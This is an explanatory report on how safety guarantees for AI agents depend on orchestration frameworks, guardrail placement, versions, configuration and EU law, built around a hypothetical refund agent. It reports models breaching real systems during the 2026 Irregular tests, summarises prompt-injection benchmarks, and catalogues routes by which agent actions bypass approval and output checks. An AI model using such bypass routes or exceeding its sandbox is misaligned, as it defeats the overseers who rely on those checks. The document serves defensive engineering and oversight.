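# AI safety guarantees that depend on third-party orchestration frameworks

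## How orchestration frameworks run an AI agent and where guardrails sit

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools, which are software functions that look up a record, send a message or move money. The model only produces text, so another program has to call it, read its output, carry out any requested action and feed the result back in. Instead of writing that program themselves, many developers install an orchestration framework, a library or service that runs the agent for them. Well-known examples include LangChain, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit).

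The agent's actions pass through the framework, so it is a natural place to put safety checks, called guardrails. A guardrail can block, change or pause an input, an output or a tool call, which is a structured request from the model to run a function. The enforcement point is the place in the running system where the guardrail's decision takes effect. A company relies on these checks when it makes a safety claim, which is a stated property of the system it has deployed. The company is responsible for the claim even though a third party writes and updates much of the code that makes it true.

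A hypothetical online shop runs a customer-service agent that reads orders with a tool named `read_order`, refunds customers with `issue_refund`, and writes replies to them. The shop makes two safety claims about the agent. Claim A is that a refund above $200 needs human approval. Claim B is that the system blocks any reply containing another customer's personal data.

### The agent loop

A customer writes that a $340 coffee machine arrived broken. What follows is a loop:

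1. **User input.** The framework puts the customer's message together with the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions) and a description of each tool.
2. **Model call.** The framework sends all of this to the model.
3. **Tool call.** The model's output is a request to run `read_order` with a particular order number.
4. **Execution.** The framework finds the function with that name and runs it with those arguments.
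5. **Result.** The framework adds the order record to the list of messages and calls the model again. This time the output requests `issue_refund` with the amount 340, so execution and result come round once more.
6. **Final reply.** When an output contains no tool call, the loop ends and the framework hands the text to the shop's application, which shows it to the customer.

LangChain's reference page for *create_agent*, the function that builds an agent, describes the same cycle: call the model, run the tools, append the responses, and repeat until no tool calls remain. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, the model can also hand the conversation to another specialist agent, and the framework then switches to that agent and continues. CrewAI puts more emphasis on teamwork, and *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) describes it as built around structured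 processes and teams of agents with roles.

According to the same account, earlier libraries for language models were collections of parts, and the developer kept track of the conversation and the order of steps. A modern framework does both. It also converts the model's raw text into a tool call with a name and arguments, and controls when the agent stops. LangChain's default limit is 9,999 steps, though LangChain advises developers to lower it in production. A mistake in the framework can therefore undermine a safety claim even if the shop's own code is correct. For example, if the framework misreads an amount, a correct rule about amounts can approve a request it should reject.

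The most important feature of the loop for claim A is that the model can only request a refund. Money moves when the framework executes that request, so a check can run after the model writes the request and before the framework executes it.

### Where each kind of guardrail attaches

| Guardrail | Place in the loop | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Before the model call | Turn away messages unrelated to orders |
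| Tool check | Before or after execution | Read the refund amount; strip other customers' data from a result |
| Human approval | Between tool call and execution | Hold the $340 refund for a manager (claim A) |
| Sandbox | Around execution | Confine code that the agent runs |
| Output check | Before the reply leaves | Stop a reply with a stranger's address in it (claim B) |

A guardrail is code that runs regardless of what the model wrote, which is the reason LangChain gives for having guardrails. An instruction in the system prompt is different because it relies on the model to follow it. If the shop wrote "never refund more than $200 without asking" there, the model would probably comply most of the time.

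Input checks differ in timing and frequency. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer can run a check in blocking mode, where the main agent waits for the result, or in parallel with the agent, which saves time but lets the agent start work before the result arrives. LangChain's "before agent" hook runs once per request. The input checks in NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, a package that adds NeMo Guardrails to LangChain agents, run before every model call, including calls that follow a tool result. Two products that advertise "input checking" can therefore examine quite different amounts of text.

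Tool checks are the guardrails closest to an agent's actions. OpenAI lets developers attach them to individual functions and recommends putting validation next to any tool that has side effects, because its input and output checks do not run for every agent in a chain.

Human approval is a tool check that may take hours to answer. When a tool needs approval, OpenAI's framework records an interruption instead of executing the call, then returns the pending request along with a saved state of the run. The shop's application approves or rejects the request and resumes the run from that state. LangChain's equivalent takes a list of tool names and needs a store for the paused conversation. Two details affect claim A. First, a plain "needs approval" flag on `issue_refund` would pause every refund, even a $5 one, so the $200 threshold requires a further rule that reads the amount. Second, the framework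 only pauses the run, and the shop has to provide the person who reviews the request. OpenAI's sample code prints the name of each pending action and then approves it automatically. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but if a shop copied the code, no person would review its refunds.

Unlike the others, a sandbox limits what an action can reach but does not check the action itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* defines it as an isolated environment with its own files, command line and controlled access to outside systems. The loop runs outside the sandbox, in the developer's application, and this separation keeps passwords and keys away from code that the model wrote, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution*. A sandbox does little to support the shop's claims. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that an agent can send out a customer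 database over a permitted network connection without leaving its sandbox.

Claim B depends on output checks. LangChain's *Guardrails* documents a ready-made component for personal data, `PIIMiddleware`. By default, it checks the customer's messages but not the agent's replies or the tool results, and it redacts what it finds and lets the message through, which falls short of the "blocks" in claim B. Its built-in detectors cover email addresses, credit card numbers, web addresses and two kinds of network address, so they miss names and street addresses. A pattern that matches email addresses also cannot distinguish the customer's own address from a stranger's. To support claim B, the shop would have to switch on the output check, choose blocking, and write a detector that compares what it finds with the record of the customer in the conversation.

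### Attachment points and ready-made checks

Frameworks vary in how much of this they provide. Some provide only attachment points, which are points in the loop where the developer's own code can run. Strands Agents, for example, emits events before and after each request, model call and tool execution. Code that listens for these events can observe or change what happens, but the events don't block anything by themselves. LangChain provides attachment points, which it calls middleware, and a few ready-made checks to put in them, including the personal-data component and human approval. OpenAI's framework falls between the two. It has slots for guardrails and a working approval mechanism, but the developer writes the actual test. In OpenAI's own example, a second model judges whether a user wants help with maths homework.

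Responsibility depends on whether the shop uses only the framework's attachment points or also a ready-made check. With attachment points alone, the shop relies on the framework to call its check at the right moment and act on the result. With a ready-made check, it also relies on someone else's definition of personal data. Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside supplier provides the check. NVIDIA's checks, for example, run in LangChain's attachment points, so if a reply that should have been stopped gets through, the fault could lie with NVIDIA, LangChain or the shop.

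The division also changes over time. Yang wrote in May 2026 that LangChain exposes hooks but ships no built-in safety checks, which does not match LangChain's current documentation. Someone must still turn the checks on, because the list of middleware in `create_agent` is empty by default and an agent built without filling it in still runs, but with no guardrails.

### Versions, dependencies and configuration

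Developers publish frameworks as packages, which are bundles of code with a name and a version number such as 1.3.2. By convention, many projects change the first number when a release is incompatible with earlier ones and the last number when it makes a small fix, but nothing enforces this, so users rely on the maintainers to follow it.

A system's dependencies are the packages it needs, and its transitive dependencies are the packages that those packages need in turn. For example, LangChain's *Agents* explains that `create_agent` builds its loop on a separate package, LangGraph. A company that installs only LangChain therefore gets LangGraph as well, and the company's guardrails run on code it didn't explicitly choose.

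Developers usually ask for a range of versions. The installation line in OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* reads `openai-agents>=0.14.0`, meaning version 0.14.0 or anything later, so the same line can install different code in March and in September. To prevent this, developers use a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, including transitive ones, so that each installation from it produces the same set. This is called pinning, and it means versions change only when somebody decides to change them. As a result, a pinned system does not pick up security fixes automatically.

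In LangChain 1.3.2 and later, the personal-data check can also cover streamed replies, which appear on the customer's screen piece by piece while the model is still writing. The check holds back the last 128 characters until more text arrives, so that it can detect an email address split across two pieces before any part is sent. Version 1.3.1 lacks this protection, and the setting that turns on output checking doesn't show whether streamed replies are covered. Even with the protection, the start of a match longer than 128 characters can reach the customer before the check has received the end.

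Finally, a guarantee depends on configuration, the settings that control how installed code behaves, such as which tools need approval. A lock file does not cover these settings, so two systems with identical packages can give opposite guarantees because one line differs. Even a correct setting does not prove that the guarantee holds. Zhang and colleagues examined 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks and needed a separate category for cases in which the framework ignored the user's configuration.

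### The classical standard for a security check

The question of what makes a check trustworthy long predates AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances, describes a mechanism called a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for building a reference monitor.

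- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that somebody can alter guarantees nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some program may skip the check, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can establish that it works in every case.

Anderson then measured a commercial system of the day, GCOS III on a Honeywell computer, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended the restriction while most of the operating system was running, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not serve as the check because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify. Anderson also pointed out that when the manufacturer maintains and improves the software, the customer cannot certify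 that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls. Anyone who installs a third-party framework has the same problem.

In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned similar concerns into design principles. One that fits agents closely is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They also caution against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check. In the shop, that caution applies when a manager approves a refund on Monday and the framework resumes it on Thursday, after a colleague has already repaid the customer by hand.

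Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. The argument for this design is that people are more likely to notice its mistakes. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a faulty rule that forbids tends to let something through, which nobody sees in normal use. For example, "Pause the tool called `issue_refund`" is a rule that forbids. If a developer renames the tool, the rule may match nothing, and refunds would then go through without a pause. "Pause every tool except `read_order`" would still pause the renamed tool.

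Engineers have struggled to meet this standard, and Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive" in practice. Anderson had hostile users in mind, and a shop worries at least as much about accidents. Constant invocation and small size matter just as much for accidents, because an unchecked path lets them through as readily as attacks. Tamper resistance depends more on the design. Yang's AgentTrust, which checks tool calls before they run, has about 5,000 lines of core code, small by Anderson's measure, but it runs in the same process as the agent and assumes that no attacker controls that process.

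Ordinary events can make the shop fall short of the standard. If an unpinned installation picks up a release in which the framework's maintainers have rewritten the approval code, outsiders have changed the check without the shop's consent, so it was never tamper-proof. If a developer leaves the output setting of the personal-data check at its default, replies go out unchecked, so the default is not fail-safe. If a nightly script clears a backlog by calling the payment service directly, a $500 refund can go out without approval. This is a bypass, an action that takes effect without passing through the enforcement point, and it means that mediation is incomplete.

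## Writing down what a safety claim depends on and who maintains each part

The nightly script breaks claim A because it pays refunds directly, even though the approval code is correct. A safety claim depends on separate facts about the deployed system, any of which can be false while the others are true. If the shop writes these facts down, it can check each one and find out who is responsible for keeping it true.

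The claim needs exact wording first. "A refund above $200" could mean a single call to `issue_refund`, or everything the shop pays back on one order. If the agent splits $340 into two refunds of $170, the single-call version of claim A still holds and no manager sees either payment. For claim B, the shop has to decide which kinds of personal data it means, and whether "reply" covers emails as well as chat messages. Because claim B uses the word "any", it also requires that no violating reply ever gets through, which is hard for a pattern-matching detector to achieve.

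### The conditions behind a claim

A guardrail protects the shop only when all of the following are true.

| Condition | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| The action reaches the check | Every refund goes through the framework's tool execution | Every reply passes the output check, whatever the channel |
| The relevant data reaches it | The rule receives the amount, in dollars | The detector receives the whole text and the current customer's record |
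| The detector recognises the violation | The rule finds that 340 is more than 200 | The detector finds a stranger's address |
| The result becomes a block | The framework holds the call until a manager answers | The application withholds the reply |
| The setting is active | `issue_refund` is on the approval list | Output checking is on |
| The running version is the tested one | The shop tested the pause on this release | The shop tested the detector and the block on this release |

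Recognizing a problem and blocking it are separate steps, though developers easily merge them because a detector that finds something seems to have worked. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) reproduced 18 repaired faults from 11 projects in which safety-relevant information failed to reach the decision that depended on it. In one, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails found a match but let the output through because nobody had connected the detector's result to the block. Fourteen of the 18 faults affected an action such as blocking, filtering or interrupting. Liao left out faults that crashed the application, so in every case the system went on working normally. Liao also chose cases that were practical to reproduce, so the collection doesn't show how common such faults are.

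### Multiplying the conditions

The shop can put a number on claim B by following violating replies through the chain. With output checking on and the tested version running, the share that the system blocks is:

P(reply reaches the check) × P(data arrives, given that the reply reached the check) × P(detector flags it, given that the data arrived) × P(system blocks it, given the flag)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 replies contain another customer's data. If 90% of them reach the check, that leaves 900. The data the check needs arrives for 98% of those, or 882. The detector flags 95% of these, or about 838. If every flag leads to a block, the system still lets about 162 violating replies through, although the detector catches 95% of the ones it can assess.

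Of those 162 replies, about 100 never reached the check, 18 arrived without the necessary data, and the detector missed 44. A perfect detector would catch only 44 more replies, while sending every reply through the existing check would catch about 93 more, if the newly covered replies resemble the rest.

If an update breaks the connection between the flag and the block, the last factor falls from 1 to 0. The detector still flags 95% of what it examines and its score on a test set doesn't change, but the system blocks nothing. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) also separates the probability of detection from the probability of enforcement, and reports that enforcement was close to zero by default in every framework tested. The paper is a preprint that also proposes its own remedy, and its result doesn't describe systems where the developer has connected and tested the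 block. The result is consistent with LangChain's default, in which agents start with an empty middleware list.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the shop needs the detector's rate on its own replies, in the form the framework delivers them. A supplier may have measured 95% on short English messages containing email addresses. If the replies that reach the shop's check are long and full of street addresses, the supplier's figure is the wrong one to multiply.

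Unlike the other factors, the setting and the version affect all replies at once. If somebody switches output checking off for three days in a 30-day month with even traffic, the monthly average falls from 838 to about 754 blocked replies per 1,000. That average doesn't show that the shop had no protection on those three days. The effect of a version change is less predictable. The new release may work as well as the old one, or better, but the shop measured its figures on the old release and no longer knows whether they apply.

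The calculation also shows that the shop cannot meet claim B as worded. To block "any" violating reply, the system would have to miss none, but it misses 162 in 1,000 and would still miss 50 if the detector were its only weakness. The shop could instead claim that its web chat blocks at least 80% of replies containing another customer's email address or card number, and state the version and date of the test. Claim A can be stronger because its rule compares two numbers, which software does reliably. The rule can still fail if a refund takes another route or an amount arrives in the wrong form.

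### The same model under different frameworks

Several groups have run the same model under different frameworks, and the results changed, often by a large amount. Published test figures for a model may therefore not apply to a shop that runs it under a different framework.

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, compared AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, with CrewAI. They built a mock university information system in each framework, with the same seven agent roles and the same access to records. They tried 13 attacks once on each of five models under both frameworks, for 130 tests in total. The agents rejected 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%) with AutoGen and 20 of 65 (30.8%) with CrewAI.

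Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to design. In their AutoGen system, an agent hands the whole conversation to a colleague, which gives the next model the full context and another opportunity to refuse. In CrewAI, a central agent delegates smaller tasks and may rephrase them, so a specialist may never see what made the original request suspicious. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate it from several others:

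- Most of the wording differed. Only two of the 13 prompts were identical in both frameworks. On those two, the agents rejected five of ten attempts under AutoGen and three of ten under CrewAI, and a single model, Amazon's Nova Pro, accounts for the whole difference. One of the two prompts was a plain request for a student's record, which the paper also describes as a baseline test.
- The category "rejected" includes runs in which the agent went round in circles and made no progress. A framework that is worse at completing tasks would therefore look safer.
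- Each combination ran once, although a model can answer the same prompt differently on another occasion.
- The paper gives no version number for either framework, so nobody can tell which release the percentages describe.

The gap also varied by model. Grok 2 rejected eight attacks under AutoGen and two under CrewAI, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each rejected six under AutoGen and five under CrewAI. Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for 10 of the 14 extra rejections under AutoGen. The two researchers also report an earlier comparison by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which gave both frameworks the same instructions, models and tools. Unit 42 concluded that most of the risks came from poor design and weak tools, whichever framework the developer used.

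*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, avoids some of these problems. Each of its 128 cases gives an agent an ordinary job and puts a hostile instruction in the material it has to read. The experiment ran every case three times on each combination of model and framework, starting from the same files and data, and the paper names the framework versions. Four models ran on all three frameworks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

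| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. The best framework also depended on the model, since MiniMax M3 did best on Hermes and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst there. The frameworks differ in their instructions, tools and permissions, so the experiment shows that the combination matters but not which part is responsible. Bai and colleagues looked for clues by comparing individual runs, but caution that this does not establish a cause. They used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge the outcomes, and its judgments of attack success matched fixed rules in 89.7% of a sample. That leaves some error in every result, but not enough to explain a fourfold difference.

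Their figures also include a measured case similar to the invented one of a detector without a block. On OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 flagged a concrete risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. So at least 29% of runs had both a warning and a successful attack. In those runs, the warning came from the model itself, and no guardrail used it to block the attack.

Averages can hide how much a model's security depends on the framework. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on three frameworks and found nearly equal average security scores of 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3 out of 100, but individual models' scores changed by up to 15 points from one framework to another. Bai and colleagues also tested two of these frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, where attacks succeeded about 55% and 42% of the time on average across the four models in the table. A ranking of frameworks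 therefore depends on the researchers' choice of models, tasks and scoring.

Researchers disagree about how much the framework affects security. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) attributes a large change in one model's ability to spot an attack to the framework alone, while *Trojan Horse* (2026) concludes that security depends mainly on the model and advises developers to choose the model first. The dispute matters less for a safety claim than it seems, because a shop can test the particular model and framework it deploys together. The percentages also measure how often a model goes along with an attack. Claims A and B are supposed to hold even when it does, so a framework with a high refusal rate leaves fewer attacks for the guardrail to stop but does not show that the guardrail works.

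### The inventory

The result applies to a combination of parts, so the shop needs a list of them. The following list would be enough for the refund agent.

| Part | In the shop | What to record | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangChain and LangGraph | Exact versions | The framework's maintainers |
| Adapters | Code that passes the customer's record to the detector and turns its verdict into a block | Version of the code and its tests | The shop or the detector's supplier |
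| Policy files | The $200 threshold, the approval list, the system prompt | Current text and who approved it | The shop |
| Model | The agent's model, and any model that acts as a detector | Exact dated version and planned retirement | The model's provider |
| Hosted services | Content filter, gateway, payment service | Version of the interface and notice period for changes | Each service's operator |
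| Transitive packages | Everything else in the lock file | Exact versions | Many separate maintainers |

A gateway is a separate service that routes the shop's model or tool traffic. Adapters are the entry developers most easily forget, because they are often a few lines written to connect two products. They carry data to the detector and return its result, so two of the six conditions depend on them. Transitive packages are also easy to overlook, because nobody at the shop chose them. For example, LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many providers, is installed on some systems only because another package needs it.

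Two more columns make the list more useful. One names the conditions that each part supports, so that when the detector's supplier announces a new version, the shop knows to repeat the tests for recognition and blocking. The other names the person at the shop who receives news of changes. Model providers may email this news, while open-source projects usually publish release notes that someone has to check.

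Companies often already have a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages in a product and their versions. It covers the framework and the transitive packages well, and lets a company quickly check whether it uses a release with a known flaw. Like a lock file, it usually leaves out settings and text such as the approval list and the system prompt. It also doesn't show how the parts connect, and the behaviour of a hosted model or filter can change while the shop's packages stay the same.

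Security companies have begun to sell a broader document called an AI bill of materials. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* argues that ordinary code and dependency scanners cannot see an agent's prompts, tools, memory or messages to other agents. Cycode sells security software and so has an interest in the argument, but these scanners do miss those components, and a small company can list them in a spreadsheet.

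The agent's tools are harder to list because some of them arrive after installation. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, includes "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" in its list of the ten main risks for agent applications. The entry covers parts that an agent connects to while running, such as tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. A list made when the shop builds its software will miss these parts. The shop can either keep a fixed list of permitted connections or have the running system record what it connects to. OWASP's list is not legally binding.

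The inventory should cover settings as carefully as code. Bai and colleagues tested attacks on six phases of an agent's operation. On all three frameworks, attacks had the highest average success rate in the phase when connections, credentials and policies are set up. Many of those attacks worked by changing a security setting during an otherwise authorised job. The record for each policy file should therefore list who may change it, and that list should not include the agent itself.

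### What licences and laws require

The inventory lists a maintainer for every part, but most maintainers owe the shop very little. LangChain, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK all use the open-source MIT licence, which provides the code "as is", without warranty, and excludes liability for damage. If a release drops the approval step and the shop pays out $50,000 in bad refunds, the licence gives the shop no claim against the maintainers.

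Many projects also publish a security policy, which typically explains how to report a flaw privately and which versions receive fixes. The shop should check that its pinned version receives them. The policy covers flaws that the maintainers accept as security problems, but they may regard a changed default as an ordinary product decision. In a paid contract, the shop could also ask the supplier for notice before any default setting changes, a minimum support period for each version, and help investigating failures.

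The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. A recruitment agent would be in that group, but a refund agent built on the same framework probably would not. The European Commission says that agents are not a separate category in the Act and that its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them.

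Article 25 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility along the supply chain. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 25*, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that turned a general-purpose assistant into a recruitment agent could therefore take on all of these duties. The provider must also have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a tool, service or component for the system. The text, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the agreement to specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

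The exception matters most for frameworks. Suppliers who make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence do not need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to document their work. The provider's duties stay the same, so a company that builds a high-risk system on an open-source framework must still show that the system complies, but it has no right to the maintainers' help. If the company buys a hosted version under a commercial licence, the requirement for an agreement would apply to that service.

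*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, also points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and change faster than the Act's provider and supplier roles. For example, if the shop ran NVIDIA's check inside LangChain, an agreement with only one of those two suppliers would not settle who is responsible for the connection between their products.

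The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

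The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU regulation, covers the security of hardware and software products. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act's reporting duties have applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. An agent the shop runs only on its own website may fall outside the regulation. The shop would probably become a manufacturer under the Act if it sold the agent to other retailers as installable software.

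Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over the third-party components they build into their products. Recital 34 of the regulation, quoted by the industrial open-source association OSADL, extends this duty to free components that nobody has placed on the market. The law firm Lewis Silkin adds that manufacturers who find a vulnerability in such a component must report it to its maintainers. The regulation covers maintainers only if they supply the software commercially, for instance by charging for it. According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, organisations that support open-source projects over the long term have lighter duties. They need a security policy and a process for handling flaws, but face no administrative fines. Individual volunteers have no duties.

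Both laws therefore make a company that builds on a free framework responsible for its product, while mostly exempting the volunteers who wrote part of it. The European Commission may set up voluntary programmes to certify the security of open-source software, under a provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024). Such a certificate could reduce the work of due diligence, but it could not show that a particular shop had put `issue_refund` on its approval list.

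### The 2026 test-partner incidents

In 2026 four AI developers had to answer for a setting that another company maintained. Irregular, an Israeli firm, tests the hacking abilities of new models in environments that are meant to be isolated. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google that their models had breached real systems during its tests. The four developers informed the public separately, with Google the last to do so.

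Anthropic and OpenAI both attributed the incidents to the test environment. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left the machines open to the internet although the models had been told they had no access (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). OpenAI blamed an incorrect configuration (StartupCafe, *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*). Irregular largely agreed, writing in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". Its chief executive later said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests and that the firm corrected the problem the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

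Each developer's safety claim that "models in this test cannot reach outside systems" depended on an active setting that Irregular maintained. Attributing the error to Irregular explains how the claim failed, but leaves open whether the developer should have confirmed the isolation before the test began and who should have noticed the outside traffic once it started. Some specialists quoted by StartupCafe thought people had exaggerated the episodes, since the developers had asked the models to find and exploit weaknesses. They added that if real systems were not part of the test, somebody should have monitored the connection and stopped the experiment at once.

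*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) treats the incidents as supplier risk, and the number of customers is part of that risk. An error at one supplier affected four developers, much as a faulty release of a popular framework would affect everyone who installed it. When Martin asked whether other clients had had the same problem, Irregular declined to say. Legal liability was also unresolved at the time.

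A contract can settle some of this in advance by stating who confirms the isolation before each run, who watches the traffic, and who must tell the affected companies and how soon. The same three questions apply to the shop if an outside firm hosts its payment gateway or content filter.

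## Finding the actions a guardrail never checks

In the invented figures for claim B, most of the violating replies that got through had never reached the detector. The shop needs to know which actions reach an enforcement point at all, and it can find out in three steps:

1. List every route by which the system can cause the effect that the claim is about.
2. Mark whether each route crosses an enforcement point.
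3. Run each route, and compare the guardrail's records with an independent record of what happened.

The list should start from the effect, because a list that starts from the agent's tools omits everything that isn't a tool. For claim A, the effect is money leaving the shop's account, so the shop looks for every program that has a key to the payment service. That search finds `issue_refund` and the nightly script, and it may also find tools whose names don't mention refunds. Suppose a tool named `close_complaint` marks a complaint as settled and, if the customer waited more than a month, pays compensation by contacting the payment service directly. The framework receives only a request to close a complaint, so an approval rule on `issue_refund` never runs.

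The agent's tools still need their own list, and the six categories in OpenAI's *Tools* can serve as a checklist. Hosted tools, such as web search, run on OpenAI's servers. Built-in tools operate a command line, edit files or control a computer's screen. Function tools are the developer's own code. An agent can also use another agent as a tool, or connect to a tool server through the Model Context Protocol. The last category is an experimental tool that passes work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex may run many commands and edit many files to carry out a request, but the framework treats the request as a single function call. A check on that call can cover the instructions, but not each command Codex runs afterward.

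### Where the OpenAI Agents SDK runs each check

If the shop builds its agent on the OpenAI Agents SDK instead of LangChain, the second step mostly involves reading, because OpenAI documents where the SDK's guardrails run.

| Check | Runs for | Does not run for |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | The first agent in the chain | Agents that take over later |
| Output guardrail | The agent that gives the final output | Other agents' output, and tool calls |
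| Tool guardrail | Function tools that carry it | Hand-overs, hosted tools, built-in tools |
| Approval | Tools with an approval setting, whichever agent uses them | Tools without one |

OpenAI runs hand-overs between agents through separate code that skips tool guardrails. This is easy to miss because a model requests a hand-over in much the same form as a tool call. Developers also have no direct way to attach a tool guardrail to an agent used as a tool.

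These boundaries can change between releases. OpenAI's JavaScript guide has described tool guardrails as applying only to functions the developer defines. In August 2026, Arcjet, which has a competing product, reported that the guide also included tools from local tool servers if the developer configures a guardrail for them. The shop should therefore read the documentation for its installed version and record that version next to its list of routes.

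Claim B shows the effect of the output limit. If one agent answers simple questions and hands difficult ones to another agent, either may write the final reply, so both need the output guardrail. If an agent emails a customer through a tool, the email text is a tool argument. The output guardrail checks only the final output, so the email needs a tool guardrail.

### Checks that finish too late

Input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, so a guardrail can examine the right request and still fail to stop an action. According to OpenAI, the model may already have used tools by the time such a guardrail trips. The Python version also runs input guardrails in parallel by default.

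Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a $150 refund, and a second model takes three seconds to screen the message for signs of fraud. Meanwhile, the agent reads the order, requests the refund, and receives the payment service's confirmation at the two-second mark. One second later, the screening model flags the message, and the framework raises an error and stops the run. Stopping the run does not reverse the completed payment, so the shop's log shows a blocked request even though the refund went through.

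Claim A still holds in this sequence if `issue_refund` has its approval rule, because a $340 refund would wait for a manager regardless of the screening. But a claim such as "the agent takes no action on messages that the fraud check rejects" would be false. The shop could make it true by setting `runInParallel` to false, so that the agent starts only after the check has passed, but every customer would then wait three seconds longer.

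Developers who copy OpenAI's sample code get a different mode depending on which sample they use. The JavaScript samples explicitly turn off parallel execution, which makes the check blocking. The basic sample in the Python guide keeps the default, so the check runs in parallel.

Output guardrails start after the agent has finished, so they can stop a reply but not a refund the agent has already made. If the reply is streamed, the customer has read it before the check begins. OpenAI also has a separate guardrail library, which by default finishes all checks before showing anything. It can also check output while a reply streams, but OpenAI's *streaming output* warns that violating text may then briefly appear.

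NVIDIA made the opposite choice for streamed replies in NeMo Guardrails. With the default setting described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, the customer receives each piece of text before the check runs on it. If the check finds a stranger's address, the stream stops, but the address is already on the screen. A second setting holds each piece until it passes the check. For claim B to hold, the shop must use that setting or turn streaming off.

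Approvals don't have this problem. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the same pause before execution for streamed runs as for others.

### Tools that run on someone else's servers

Where a tool runs determines who can check it. When a developer connects a remote tool server as a hosted tool, OpenAI's service calls the server directly, without going through the developer's code. Hosted servers support approval, but the default is "never", according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

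Suppose the shop's payment company offers a tool server, and a developer connects it so that the agent can look up transactions. If the server also offers a refund function, the agent gains a second way to pay customers that doesn't require approval. The developer can limit the connection to named tools or require approval for the refund function. The approval setting applies to a tool by name, regardless of the refund amount. The shop could therefore require approval for every refund through the server, and have its own application approve those of $200 or less and send the rest to a manager.

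Alternatively, the shop's own program can make the connection. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends this when the developer's system should control connections, filtering or approvals. The Python version of the framework has an approval setting for local tool servers, according to *human in the loop*, the Python edition of the approval guide, but the options that OpenAI lists for the JavaScript version include none. The framework may also fetch a server's list of tools each time an agent runs, so the server's operator can add a route without any change at the shop, unless there is a fixed list of permitted tools.

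The hosted command line has no approval setting, because the commands run in a container that OpenAI runs. OpenAI lets developers restrict which internet addresses the container can reach, so the shop could block the payment service. Codex, one of OpenAI's own products, automatically reviews risky actions, but OpenAI warns that applications built with the Agents SDK do not inherit this review.

### Claim A across a hand-over

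The shop's system grows, and it splits the work between a front-desk agent that greets customers and a returns agent that handles refunds. The customer with the broken $340 coffee machine writes again:

1. The message reaches the front-desk agent, and that agent's input guardrails run.
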